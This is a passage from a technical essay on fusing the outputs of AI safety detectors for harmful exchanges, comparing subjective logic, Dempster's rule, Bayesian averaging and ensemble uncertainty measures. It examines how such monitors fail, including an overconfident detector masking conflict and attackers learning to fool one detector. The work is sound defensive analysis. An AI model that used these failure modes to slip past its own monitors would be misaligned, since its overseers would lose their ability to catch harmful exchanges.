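p^(α − 1) · (1 − p)^(β − 1), with α = r + 2a and β = s + 2(1 − a)

The mean of the distribution, α / (α + β), equals the projected probability. With a base rate of 0.5, an opinion based on no evidence is Beta(1, 1), which is flat. Eighteen observations for and eighteen against give Beta(19, 19), which peaks at 0.5. Both distributions have a mean of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.29 for the first and 0.08 for the second.

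Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues (2014) criticize this correspondence in *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?*, pointing out that Jøsang published several different conversions between 1997 and 2013, and that the two parameters of a Beta distribution cannot determine the three free numbers in an opinion. They are right about the parameters, because the match is one-to-one only if we know the base rate. For example, Beta(2, 2) could mean one observation each way with a base rate of 0.5, or 0.5 observations for and 1.5 against with a base rate of 0.75.

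The changing conversions matter less. Van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl (2018) reply in *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* that Jøsang's book settles on one conversion. The choice of conversion also doesn't affect fusion by counts, because W cancels out of the formulas.

### Adding the counts

Cumulative fusion adds the sources' evidence counts. Jøsang (2018), in *Categories of Belief Fusion*, recommends it for independent sources, such as separate fingerprint, voice and face sensors that check the same person's identity. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026), which applies subjective logic to safety cases, takes this independence to mean that the sources' evidence does not overlap. Detectors that learned from the same labelled examples may well not be independent in this sense.

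In the opposed case, one detector contributes 18 observations for "harmful" and the other 18 for "benign". The fused opinion is (18/38, 18/38, 2/38), or (0.474, 0.474, 0.053), exactly the result of Dempster's rule. We can also fuse the opinions directly, without converting them to counts:

b = (b₁ · u₂ + b₂ · u₁) / K

d = (d₁ · u₂ + d₂ · u₁) / K

u = u₁ · u₂ / K, with K = u₁ + u₂ − u₁ · u₂

Dezert and colleagues show how this K differs from the 1 − κ in Dempster's rule:

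K = 1 − κ − b₁ · b₂ − d₁ · d₂

The two subtracted products measure agreement. Opposed detectors have none, so K and 1 − κ are both 0.19 and the rules coincide.

Cumulative fusion and Dempster's rule give different results when detectors agree. Under cumulative fusion, two reports of (0.9, 0, 0.1) add up to 36 observations for "harmful", which gives (0.947, 0, 0.053), while Dempster's rule gives (0.99, 0, 0.01). Dempster's rule multiplies the two uncertainties, whereas in cumulative fusion doubling the observations cuts the uncertainty by about half. With ten such detectors, the uncertainty is 0.011 under cumulative fusion and one in ten billion under Dempster's rule.

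Dezert and colleagues call it illogical that the product b₁ · b₂ adds nothing to the belief in "harmful". Their objection depends on treating masses as probabilities that the sources are reliable, which can be multiplied. Subjective logic instead adds counts of evidence, and multiplying those counts has no meaning here. It is more useful to ask whether a service wants to estimate a rate or settle a fact.

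Cumulative fusion estimates a rate. When the evidence consists of actual observations of one unknown rate, it is ordinary Bayesian updating of a Beta distribution. In Wang's example, where 600 of 1,000 requests were harmful, Dempster's rule gave near-certainty, but cumulative fusion gives a sensible answer of (0.599, 0.399, 0.002). Likewise, if two thirds of the detectors output (0.9, 0, 0.1) and the rest output (0, 0.9, 0.1), belief in "harmful" never exceeds two thirds, however many detectors there are.

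Cumulative fusion is too cautious, though, when independent detectors agree about a single exchange, which is either harmful or benign. If each of two detectors' reports of harm alone would raise the probability of harm from 0.5 to 0.95, Bayes' rule gives 0.997 when both report it. Dempster's rule gives a projected probability of 0.995, but cumulative fusion gives only 0.974.

Jøsang has a separate procedure for single facts, called uncertainty maximisation. After fusion, it moves as much belief and disbelief as possible into uncertainty without changing the projected probability. In his example, witnesses confidently contradict each other about whether Oswald shot Kennedy. Their combined testimony is inconclusive, so he thinks it natural for the opinion to be uncertain.

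This step hides the conflict we want to detect. With a base rate of 0.5, it turns the opposed result into (0, 0, 1), the opinion of a detector with no evidence. With a base rate of 0.1, it gives (0.421, 0, 0.579), which looks like a moderately suspicious opinion from a single detector. Van der Heijden and colleagues advise applying it only when all the opinions have been collected and someone has to make a decision. A service that needs to detect conflict should check for it before this step.

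### Averaging, weighting and compromise

If the sources share evidence, adding their counts overstates the total. Jøsang's example is a jury, whose members have all heard the same testimony. Averaging fusion therefore takes the mean of the counts. The opposed case becomes nine observations on each side, or (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). When two detectors both report (0.9, 0, 0.1), the fused opinion is also (0.9, 0, 0.1).

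A silent source does change the average. If nine silent detectors join one that reports (0.9, 0, 0.1), the mean is 1.8 observations for "harmful" and the belief falls from 0.9 to 0.47. Jøsang defends this for surveys of opinion, where the result should reflect a lack of belief. It makes little sense when a guard is silent only because it cannot read the language of a request.

Weighted fusion avoids the problem by giving each source's counts a weight of 1 − u, so a detector with no evidence has no influence. Van der Heijden and colleagues recommend it for varied sources that are highly certain only in specific situations, which describes a collection of specialized guards quite well.

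Consensus and compromise fusion has no equivalent operation on evidence counts. It keeps the belief that all sources share, then multiplies their remaining beliefs. When two remaining beliefs contradict each other, it assigns their product to the union of the two answers, much as Dubois and Prade's rule does. Van der Heijden and colleagues have in mind doctors with different expertise who suggest different causes. The group can be sure that one of those causes is right without knowing which. For the two guards in Zadeh's example, the method gives 0.99 to {cyber, biological} and 0.01 to benign.

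But with only two answers, the union is the whole frame, which counts as uncertainty. The opposed case becomes (0.09, 0.09, 0.82), so this operator loses the distinction, as Yager's rule does. The published formula also divides by zero if two detectors both report (0.9, 0, 0.1), because nothing is left to compromise over. Jøsang now recommends a simpler substitute, which applies weighted fusion and then moves conflicting beliefs to sets of two or more answers that are smaller than the frame. It gives the same result for the guards. With only two answers, no such set exists, so the opposed case stays at (0.45, 0.45, 0.10).

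| Operator | Treatment of evidence | Opposed | Two that agree | One silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | adds counts | (0.474, 0.474, 0.053) | (0.947, 0, 0.053) | (0.9, 0, 0.1) |
| Averaging | averages counts | (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | (0.9, 0, 0.1) | (0.818, 0, 0.182) |
| Weighted | averages counts, weighted by 1 − u | (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | (0.9, 0, 0.1) | (0.9, 0, 0.1) |
| Consensus and compromise | keeps shared belief, moves conflict to unions | (0.09, 0.09, 0.82) | undefined | (0.9, 0, 0.1) |

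Subjective logic also includes Dempster's rule, under the name constraint fusion. Jøsang thinks the rule suits people who must agree on a choice. If Alice and Bob strongly prefer different films and each rejects the other's favorite, the right answer is a third film that both find barely acceptable, and applying the rule to Zadeh's numbers gives that result. Jøsang thinks the long dispute over the rule comes from judging it on situations it doesn't suit, like condemning life vests because they protect badly in car crashes.

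His procedure for choosing an operator is based on whether sources in total conflict should still produce a result, whether identical opinions should reinforce each other, whether a source with no evidence should affect the result, and how conflicting belief should be handled. For safety detectors, these criteria suggest cumulative fusion if the detectors' evidence is independent and weighted fusion if it overlaps.

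This is more useful than a search for one correct rule, but it relies on intuition about each situation. Lance Kaplan, who sides with the Bayesians, makes a related complaint in the foreword to Jøsang's book. He knew of no statistical verification of belief theories and wrote that their proponents typically justify them with anecdotal examples. He was more hopeful about subjective logic because its results can be compared with exact Bayesian ones, through its link to Beta distributions and their many-answer versions, Dirichlet distributions.

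### Vacuity and dissonance

Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2018), in *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, give separate measures for missing and conflicting evidence. Vacuity is simply u. Dissonance multiplies each belief by how evenly it balances the beliefs in other answers. The balance between two beliefs is

Bal = 1 − |b − d| / (b + d)

Bal is 1 when b and d are equal and 0 when one of them is zero. With two answers, dissonance is (b + d) · Bal, which simplifies to twice the smaller of b and d.

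The simplified form is also safer because the general formula can produce 0/0, which Jøsang and colleagues say to treat as 1. Taken literally, this rule gives the one-sided opinion (0.9, 0, 0.1) a dissonance of 0.9, when it should be zero.

The next table applies both measures after cumulative fusion, with a base rate of 0.5.

| Case | Fused opinion | Projected probability | Vacuity | Dissonance |
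|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | (0, 0, 1) | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Opposed | (0.474, 0.474, 0.053) | 0.50 | 0.053 | 0.947 |
| Weakly opposed: (0.1, 0, 0.9) and (0, 0.1, 0.9) | (0.091, 0.091, 0.818) | 0.50 | 0.818 | 0.182 |
| Agreeing | (0.947, 0, 0.053) | 0.97 | 0.053 | 0 |

These methods can therefore keep missing evidence apart from conflicting evidence. The silent and opposed cases have the same projected probability but lie near opposite ends of both scales. The measures also vary by degree, unlike Belnap's four states, so two detectors that disagree weakly are rated as mostly uninformed and only slightly in conflict.

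When there are two possible answers, vacuity, dissonance and the difference between b and d add up to one. Jøsang and colleagues call this difference monosonance. A service could therefore report how much of its evidence is missing, how much is evenly opposed and how much favors one side.

Entropy, a common alternative, measures how evenly a probability distribution is spread, so it cannot distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence. *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with a three-class classifier. Dirichlet parameters of (1, 1, 1) represent no evidence and (50, 50, 50) represent a great deal of conflicting evidence, but both give equal probabilities and therefore maximum entropy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021) makes the same comparison with two classes and uses vacuity to detect texts unlike those in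 the training data. Evidential networks have to learn to output amounts of evidence, which ordinary classifiers do not do.

Vacuity and dissonance do not depend on cumulative fusion. Dempster's rule gives the same triple in the opposed case, and so the same values for both measures. With Yager's rule or consensus and compromise fusion, vacuity is 0.82 and dissonance is 0.18. These values wrongly suggest that most of the evidence is missing, because the fusion step has removed information that the measures cannot recover.

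### What a fused opinion cannot show

A single detector with evidence from 36 similar exchanges, 18 of them harmful, would have the opinion (0.474, 0.474, 0.053), the same as the fused opinion of two opposed detectors. Adding counts preserves the amount of evidence on each side but not which detector supplied it.

Jøsang and colleagues recognize that dissonance can arise because a sensor failed, because an adversary manipulated it, or because the situation itself varies and every observation is accurate. These causes call for different remedies.

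Storing each detector's opinion alongside the fused one solves this. In the opposed case, each detector's opinion has a dissonance of zero and the fused opinion has a dissonance of 0.947, so the conflict must lie between the detectors. In the evenly mixed case, the single detector's opinion has a dissonance of 0.947 before any fusion.

Stored opinions also make it possible to undo a fusion. *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007) defines this operation, which for cumulative fusion amounts to subtracting counts. If the detector that reported "benign" turns out to be faulty, the service can subtract that detector's 18 observations and recover (0.9, 0, 0.1). The fused opinion alone does not show which observations came from that detector.

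### Opinions with no uncertainty

When u = 0, the conversion r = 2b/u divides by zero, and the opinion represents an infinite number of observations. Adding any finite amount of evidence then has no effect. If one detector reports (0.5, 0.5, 0), a hundred others that report (0.9, 0, 0.1) do not change the result.

Reporting a lack of evidence as (0.5, 0.5, 0) therefore does even more damage here than under Dempster's rule.

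If several opinions have zero uncertainty, the formulas need a special case. Van der Heijden and colleagues found that an earlier version still divided by zero when two such opinions were combined with a third that had some uncertainty. Their correction discards the third and takes a weighted average of the other two, normally with equal weights. Dezert and colleagues, otherwise harsh critics, do not consider the zero-uncertainty case a very serious problem, because the rule approaches a plain average as two equal uncertainties shrink to zero.

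For plain probabilities, cumulative fusion becomes the linear average, which has some advantages over Dempster's rule. If two detectors both output the base rate of 0.001, the fused result is still 0.001, while Dempster's rule gives about one in a million. Fusing (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which conflict totally, gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), but Dempster's rule is undefined in this case.

Very small uncertainties are a more practical worry than exact zeros. Suppose one detector reports (0.9, 0, 0.1) and another contradicts it.

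| Second detector | Its observations for "benign" | Fused opinion |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.9, 0.1) | 18 | (0.474, 0.474, 0.053) |
| (0, 0.99, 0.01) | 198 | (0.083, 0.908, 0.009) |
| (0, 0.999, 0.001) | 1,998 | (0.009, 0.990, 0.001) |

The second detector's belief in "benign" rises only from 0.9 to 0.999, but its evidence increases 111-fold and the dissonance of the result falls from 0.947 to 0.018. An overconfident detector can therefore hide a conflict almost completely. Dempster's rule gives the same results for these pairs, so using it instead doesn't prevent this. A service needs to base u on measurements, or the most overconfident detector will dominate the combined result.

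### Where trust values come from

Subjective logic allows for unreliable sources through trust discounting. The service bases its opinion of each detector on the detector's track record. It then discounts the detector's reports as before, using the projected probability of that opinion as α.

Suppose a service has checked a guard 18 times and found it right every time. Its trust in the guard is (0.9, 0, 0.1), which projects to 0.95 with a base rate of 0.5. A report of (0.9, 0, 0.1) from this guard becomes (0.855, 0, 0.145), which is equivalent to about 12 observations instead of 18.

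The trust opinion for a guard that nobody has checked is (0, 0, 1), which projects to its base rate. With a base rate of 0.5, the guard's report becomes (0.45, 0, 0.55), equivalent to 1.6 observations. With a base rate of 0.9, it becomes (0.81, 0, 0.19), equivalent to 8.5. The untested guard's influence depends entirely on how reliable the service assumes new guards to be. Subjective logic makes that assumption explicit but doesn't provide a value for it.

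Jøsang's tutorial also warns against double counting. If two advisers repeat what they heard from the same hidden source, discounting each and then adding their counts includes that source's evidence twice. His remedy is to find the original source, combine the advisers' trust in it, and then use its opinion once. For detectors, this would require knowing which ones learned from the same labels or the same older model.

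## Bayesian averaging and what it can represent

Many Bayesians would say that handling a middling score doesn't require a new theory. The link between opinions and Beta distributions is already part of ordinary probability theory, and a probability distribution can show both the amount of evidence and its direction. People use "Bayesian" for at least four ways of combining detectors, and whether a particular system shows both depends on which one its designers mean. The table applies each method to the opposed case, with the two reports converted to probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05.

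| Method | Main assumption | Result for 0.95 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model averaging | Exactly one detector is the true model of the labels | Near 0.95 or near 0.05, whichever detector did better in the past |
| Ensemble average | All members deserve equal weight | 0.50 |
| Product of likelihood ratios | The detectors err independently | 0.50 at even prior odds |
| Learned model of each detector's errors | Past errors are a guide to future ones | Depends on how often exchanges with this pair of outputs proved harmful |

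### Averaging models and combining them

Bayesian model averaging takes a weighted mean of the models' predictions, where each weight w is the posterior probability that the model is the true one. Suppose a service tests two detectors on 1,000 labelled exchanges. A detector's log loss on one exchange is −ln(q), where q is the probability that it gave to the correct label. If its average log loss is L, it gave all 1,000 labels together a probability of e^(−1000·L). For two detectors that start with equal weights and differ by 0.01 in average log loss,

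w₁ / w₂ = e^(1000 × 0.01) = e^10 ≈ 22,000

A gap of 0.01 is tiny, about the difference between giving the correct label a probability of 0.90 and giving it 0.891. Yet the better detector now has practically all the weight in the average, so if it reports 0.95 and the other reports 0.05, the result is 0.95. With the same gap over only 100 exchanges, the ratio would be 2.7 and the result 0.71.

The gap may also be due to chance. If the difference in log loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 across exchanges, its average over 1,000 exchanges has a standard error of about 0.016, which is larger than the gap.

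This behavior comes from an assumption of the method, not from a mistake in Bayes' rule. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, explains that the method assumes exactly one of the models produced all the data, and that the weights express only our uncertainty about which one. He calls it "soft model selection". In his example, points on a plane belong to a class if they lie inside at least two of three circles. An equal vote among the circles is always right, but Bayesian model averaging moves its weight to a single circle, so its accuracy falls as the training data grow. Minka adds that the weight would eventually move to one model even if two models had error rates of 20% and 19.99%.

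Reviewers produced the labels, so the assumption that one of the safety detectors generated them is false. The weights also don't reflect how the detectors complement each other, which *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) identifies as the central weakness of posterior weighting. A detector that performs poorly overall but catches biological misuse that every other detector misses would get almost no weight.

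Minka's remedy is to apply the same method to combinations of models. The service then estimates which weighted mixture of detectors best explains the labels, and with more data it moves towards the best mixture instead of the best single detector.

An ensemble average is more accurately called Bayesian when its members are copies of one network trained from different random starting points. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) argues that each run finds a different good explanation of the data, so an equal average approximates Bayesian model averaging over all the explanations. This argument does not cover a misuse classifier and a monitor that learned from different labels for different purposes. Averaging their outputs may work well, but not because of Bayes' rule.

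### What a distribution can hold

The strongest Bayesian argument is that the information is lost by reporting only a mean. Beta(1, 1), which matches the silent case, and Beta(19, 19), which matches the opposed case, both have a mean of 0.5, but Beta(1, 1) is much wider. Keeping the whole distribution therefore distinguishes the two cases, though it doesn't settle whether the extra width should change a decision.

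Beta(19, 19) still does not show whether two detectors disagreed or one detector saw an even mix, but a slightly larger Bayesian model does. Suppose each detector works properly on a given exchange with probability 0.9, a working detector reports the truth, and a failed one reports "harmful" or "benign" at random. Before any reports, the probability that both are working is 0.81. If they then contradict each other, and the prior odds of harm are even, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.474 that only the first is working, 0.474 that only the second is, and 0.053 that neither is. These are the same figures as for the two witnesses who disagreed about the fallen limb. (Haenni and Hartmann's figures for random errors differed slightly because they assumed no prior probability of harm.) The probability of harm is 0.5 with or without the reports, but the probability that both detectors are working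 falls from 0.81 to 0, so probability theory can represent the conflict explicitly.

This approach requires a prior probability of harm and a model of how failed detectors behave, but a service facing a new kind of misuse may have no good basis for either.

*False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) raises a more general objection to additive probabilities, in which the probabilities of a claim and its denial must sum to one. It argues that any such system tends to give high probability to certain false claims. For example, with no evidence, Beta(1, 1) gives a probability of 0.98 to the claim that the rate of harm lies outside the range from 0.49 to 0.51, which is false if the true rate is 0.5. Even Beta(19, 19) gives that claim a probability of about 0.90. A vacuous belief function gives the same claim a belief of zero.

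This is a good reason to be careful with narrow claims about a rate, but a weaker reason to abandon probabilities when judging whether one exchange is harmful, because the service can check those probabilities against outcomes. According to the 2016 paper, non-additive beliefs also need to meet a further condition, called validity, so adopting belief functions does not automatically solve the problem.

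### Splitting the entropy of an ensemble

Engineers who run ensembles often try to recover the missing distinction from the members' outputs. They use entropy, which for a probability p of harm is

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The usual method takes the entropy of the average prediction and splits it into two parts:

H(average of the pᵢ) = average of the H(pᵢ) + disagreement

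*Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2026) describes the standard interpretation. The average entropy of the members represents aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the data and would remain even if we knew the right model. Disagreement among the members represents epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right model.

The worked cases are a simple test of that reading. The table treats two detectors as members of an ensemble.

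| Outputs | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5, no evidence | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5, good evidence of an even mix | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.5, the second with no evidence | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.21 |

The split separates confident conflict from everything else, but it does not identify missing evidence. If all members output 0.5, it classifies their uncertainty as pure chance, whether they have no evidence or have evidence that the odds are even. In the last row, one detector's lack of evidence appears as disagreement.

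No other measure of spread would help in the first two rows, because the outputs are identical. Each member would have to output more than a single probability.

A Bayesian can reply that members with no evidence should not all output 0.5. If they were a fair sample from Beta(1, 1), their outputs would spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the disagreement would be 0.28 bits. A sample from Beta(19, 19) would give a disagreement of only 0.02 bits. So the split works reasonably well if training produces that spread.

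Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case where the best available prediction is 0.5 in two regions, but for different reasons. All the training data come from the first region, where the labels are fair coin flips. In the second, a single hidden fact determines every label, and the training data contain no information about it. More labels would never improve predictions in the first region, but one label from the second would reveal all the others there.

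Young proves that if training drives each member towards the best prediction, their disagreement falls to zero while a full bit of real ignorance remains. In his experiments, the ensemble's estimate of this ignorance fell about a thousandfold while the true value stayed flat. Members that fit one fixed dataset exactly do disagree, but how much they disagree depends on their random starting values and a training setting, so the estimate may be far too large or far too small.

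Even when the members do spread out, measured disagreement is not highest under complete ignorance, which *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists among the known faults. Disagreement reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the members are certain of harm and half are certain of no harm, but it is 0.28 bits when their probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, questioned whether these uncertainty measures are suitable at all.

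High disagreement does not prove that any classifier had strong evidence, either. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that ensemble members often give extreme probabilities on inputs far from their training data, which mainly shows that the input is unfamiliar. For example, two classifiers might output 0.98 and 0.02 for a request in a language they weren't trained on, making missing evidence look like a conflict between well-informed classifiers.

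Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, found a further problem with small ensembles. When the average entropy of N members is at most 1/N bits, average entropy and disagreement cannot vary independently, and if the members are confident enough, disagreement must be the smaller of the two. Suppose one detector outputs 0 and another outputs 0.05, fifty times a base rate of 0.001. The average entropy is 0.14 bits and the disagreement is only 0.03 bits. Safety detectors usually operate in this range because most traffic is harmless. In tests on image classifiers with 4 million to 41 million parameters, disagreement's share of the total fell as the networks grew, to about 20% for the largest. Adding members raised the share again, but a service with only two detectors cannot do that.

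The measure remains popular for practical reasons. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges its drawbacks but still uses it, partly because it has worked well for choosing what to label next and for spotting unfamiliar inputs. This seems a fair reason to use it as a warning signal, but a low value is not evidence that the members have any relevant information.

### When harm is rare

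The worked cases have assumed even prior odds, which hides a large difference between two ways of reading a detector's report. A likelihood ratio is the probability of a report if the exchange is harmful, divided by its probability if the exchange is benign. A detector that reports "harmful" on 95% of harmful exchanges and 5% of benign ones has a ratio of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. If it makes errors equally often in both directions, its report of "benign" has a ratio of 1/19. Bayes' rule then multiplies:

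posterior odds = prior odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂

With a base rate of 0.001, the prior odds of harm are 1 to 999. Two opposed detectors multiply those odds by 19 and 1/19, which cancel, so the probability of harm is still 0.001. Cumulative fusion, which adds the detectors' evidence counts, gives a probability of 0.474 for the same pair, even with the base rate set to 0.001.

| Reports | Product of likelihood ratios | Cumulative fusion, projected probability |
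|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| One "harmful" | 0.019 | 0.900 |
| Two "harmful" | 0.265 | 0.947 |
| One "harmful", one "benign" | 0.001 | 0.474 |

The product treats each report as evidence about this exchange. When harm is this rare, false alarms from a good detector far outnumber real cases of harm, so one report raises the probability only to about 2%. Cumulative fusion instead estimates a rate, treating the opposed reports as if reviewers had found 18 harmful exchanges among 36 similar ones. If they really had, 0.474 would be a sensible answer and the overall base rate would hardly matter.

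A detector's output is usually the first kind of evidence, so a service that converts it into 18 imaginary past cases will refuse a great many harmless exchanges.

The larger Bayesian model from earlier is also more useful at this base rate, because it indicates which detector has probably failed. At even odds, it gave no reason to suspect one detector more than the other. Here, the probability that the detector reporting "harmful" is working on this exchange falls to about 0.001, and the probability that the other one is working rises to about 0.95. Under this model, the alarm is almost certainly false.

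The final probability is 0.001 in both the silent case and the opposed case, so a service must also store the ratios to treat them differently.

The calculation is also accurate only if the detectors' errors are independent. Among 100,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful, the service should expect about 4,750 in which the first detector reports "harmful" and the second "benign", with about 5 of those, or 0.1%, harmful. If reviewers check a sample of such conflicts and find that 5% are harmful, the ratios don't apply to those exchanges. Attackers who have learned to fool the second detector could easily produce this result. A learned model of the detectors' errors can correct for this by estimating how often each pair of reports occurs in harmful and in benign exchanges.

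### Pearl's objections to belief functions

Pearl asked in 1990 why anyone should carry mass functions around when likelihoods would do. If the prior is an ordinary probability distribution, Dempster's rule uses only one number from a mass function for each answer x:

λ(x) = Σ m(A), over all sets A that contain x

This is the plausibility of x, and it acts as a likelihood. The report (0.9, 0, 0.1) gives "harmful" a plausibility of 1 and "benign" 0.1, a ratio of 10. The earlier conversion gave 19 because it corresponds to a failed detector that reports at random, whereas this conversion corresponds to one that always reports "harmful". The opposing report has a ratio of 1/10, so the two ratios cancel and the probability of harm stays at the base rate of 0.001. Dempster's rule gives the same result when the base rate is included as a third mass function.

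In a later reply to critics, *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl complained that nobody had told him what this conversion loses. For safety detectors, it loses the distinction between missing and conflicting evidence, because the silent, opposed and evenly mixed cases all have a ratio of 1. Pearl had allowed that masses might help to trace contradictions or find gaps in knowledge, but he doubted that the interval between belief and plausibility measures either. With two answers, the interval's width is the ignorance mass, so he is wrong about ignorance. But he is right about conflict, because the interval is narrow both when strong detectors disagree and when they agree. It may therefore be worth keeping the masses until someone has to decide, even if the decision uses only the ratio.

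His objection about rules is harder to answer. Suppose a type of request is harmful with certainty 0.9 if it is in English and 0.7 if it is not. If we don't know the language, our belief in harm should be at least 0.7. Systems based on belief functions often encode each rule as "either the condition is false or the request is harmful" and combine the two with Dempster's rule. That gives a belief of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, because we can prove harm without knowing the language only if both rules hold.

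Pearl reports that Dubois and Prade proposed treating rules as constraints on belief functions instead of as evidence to combine. He found their results very encouraging but feared that the computation would become unwieldy. For a service that knows 60% of its traffic is in English, taking the weighted average, 0.82, is easier.

Pearl's best-known objection uses three prisoners, one of whom will be executed, each with probability 1/3. The first prisoner asks a guard to name another prisoner who will go free, and the guard names the second. Dempster's rule then gives the first prisoner a belief of 1/2 in his own execution. It would also have given 1/2 if the guard had named the third prisoner, so just asking the question makes his prospects look worse. A Bayesian who assumes that the guard chooses evenly when he has a choice keeps the first prisoner's probability of execution at 1/3 and raises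 the third's to 2/3.

Shafer replied that Dempster's rule does not apply here because it requires sources without systematic bias, and this guard never names the man who asked. He added that careless Bayesians make the same mistake if they condition on "the second prisoner will go free" and ignore how they learned it. A careful Bayesian needs to know how the guard chooses whom to name, but may have no evidence about that.

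Pearl answered with an example in which a thousand guards, who know nothing of each other, all name the second prisoner. Their failure to name the third strongly suggests that he is the one who will die, yet Dempster's rule still assigns 1/2 to the first prisoner dying. Pearl thought it was better to assume any reasonable procedure for how the guards choose a name than to ignore how they choose, and he asked Shafer for a precise test of when the rule must not be used.

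Pearl's demand is reasonable for automatic systems. A guard model that can rule out fraud or weapons in an exchange, but never malware, is like the prison guard. If it rules out fraud, the fact that it did not rule out weapons is also evidence. Shafer's condition correctly excludes this case, but engineers have to notice the bias themselves, and once they describe it, they have most of what a Bayesian calculation needs.

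### The boxer, the wrestler and the coin

*The Boxer, the Wrestler, and the Coin Flip* (Gelman, 2006) tests whether methods that separate ignorance from chance can keep them separate when new information arrives. In its example, the world's best boxer fights the world's best wrestler, and we have no idea who will win. Someone also flips a fair coin. A friend who knows both results tells us that either the boxer won and the coin landed heads, or the wrestler won and it landed tails.

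Robust Bayesian inference considers a range of priors instead of choosing one, so it lets the boxer's chance be anything from 0 to 1. The table shows the probabilities before and after the friend's message. For belief functions, the limits are belief and plausibility.

| Method | Heads, before | Heads, after | Boxer won, before | Boxer won, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes with even odds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
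| Robust Bayes | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Belief functions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |

When we learn that the coin matched the winner, robust Bayes makes the coin flip as unknown as the fight, while belief functions remove the ignorance about the fight. Neither change seems justified, because a fair coin matches the winner half the time whoever wins, so the match contains no information about the fight.

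A safety system could have the same problem. Suppose we know that one exchange belongs to a category that is half harmful and half benign, (0.5, 0.5, 0), and we have no evidence about another, (0, 0, 1). We then learn that the two are either both harmful or both benign. Dempster's rule changes the second exchange to (0.5, 0.5, 0), which turns missing evidence into apparent knowledge of an even mix.

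Pearl had used the same setup in a story about a man who guesses the filling of a sandwich by flipping a coin. His belief that his guess is right starts at 0 but rises to 1/2 whether he learns that the filling is ham or turkey. Anyone who acted on these beliefs might pay to learn the filling, although knowing it could not affect the odds. Shafer points out that ranges of priors also violate Pearl's principle, as robust Bayes does here with the coin. Smets would bet using the pignistic probability, which is 1/2 throughout. That solves the problem in the sandwich story but not in the three prisoners story, where the pignistic probability still rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

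The best reply to Gelman came from a reader, Mike Grosskopf, whose letter Gelman (2011) published in *The boxer, the wrestler, and the coin flip, again*. Grosskopf separates the result of this fight from the boxer's chance of winning going into it. He argues that we can give the result a probability of 1/2 after the message, as long as we remain just as uncertain about the boxer's chance as we were before. A Bayesian who starts with Beta(1, 1) for that chance stays just as uncertain, because the message is equally likely whatever the chance was. With the same separation, the service could assign the unfamiliar exchange a probability of 1/2 and still record that it has no information about how often such exchanges are harmful.

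## Turning detector scores into evidence, and the problem of dependent detectors

The fusion rules in the earlier sections take triples such as (0.9, 0, 0.1) as input, but an ordinary detector outputs only a score. At even prior odds, a score p fits every triple in which the harmful mass plus half the ignorance mass equals p. A score of 0.95 fits triples from (0.95, 0.05, 0) to (0.9, 0, 0.1), so the ignorance mass is at most 0.1. A score of 0.5 fits triples from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0, 0, 1), so the ignorance mass can be anything from 0 to 1.

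No fusion rule can distinguish the two cases, because it receives 0.5 in both. The missing information has to come from measured error rates, labelled examples, or a detector that outputs more than one number.

### Ignorance from measured error rates

The simplest method is to discount each detector's reports according to its measured reliability α, which is not the same as its accuracy. A detector that always guesses is right half the time on balanced data, but its α should be zero. If a detector guesses at random whenever it is unreliable, its accuracy is α + (1 − α)/2, so α is twice the accuracy minus one.

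A single α is still too crude for a detector that makes one kind of error much more often than the other. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested language models as moderators on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half harmful and half benign. One model flagged 85% of the benign items, and another missed 54% of the harmful ones.

These rates determine how much evidence a verdict carries. A flag's likelihood ratio is (1 − miss rate) / false-alarm rate. If we give "harmful" a plausibility of 1 and "benign" the inverse of that ratio, as in Pearl's conversion, then

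mass on harmful after a flag = 1 − false-alarm rate / (1 − miss rate)

mass on benign after no flag = 1 − miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)

and the rest is undecided. The last two columns below apply these formulas to Hu's rates.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | Harmful mass after a flag | Benign mass after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.71 | 0.90 |
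| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.08 | 0.49 |

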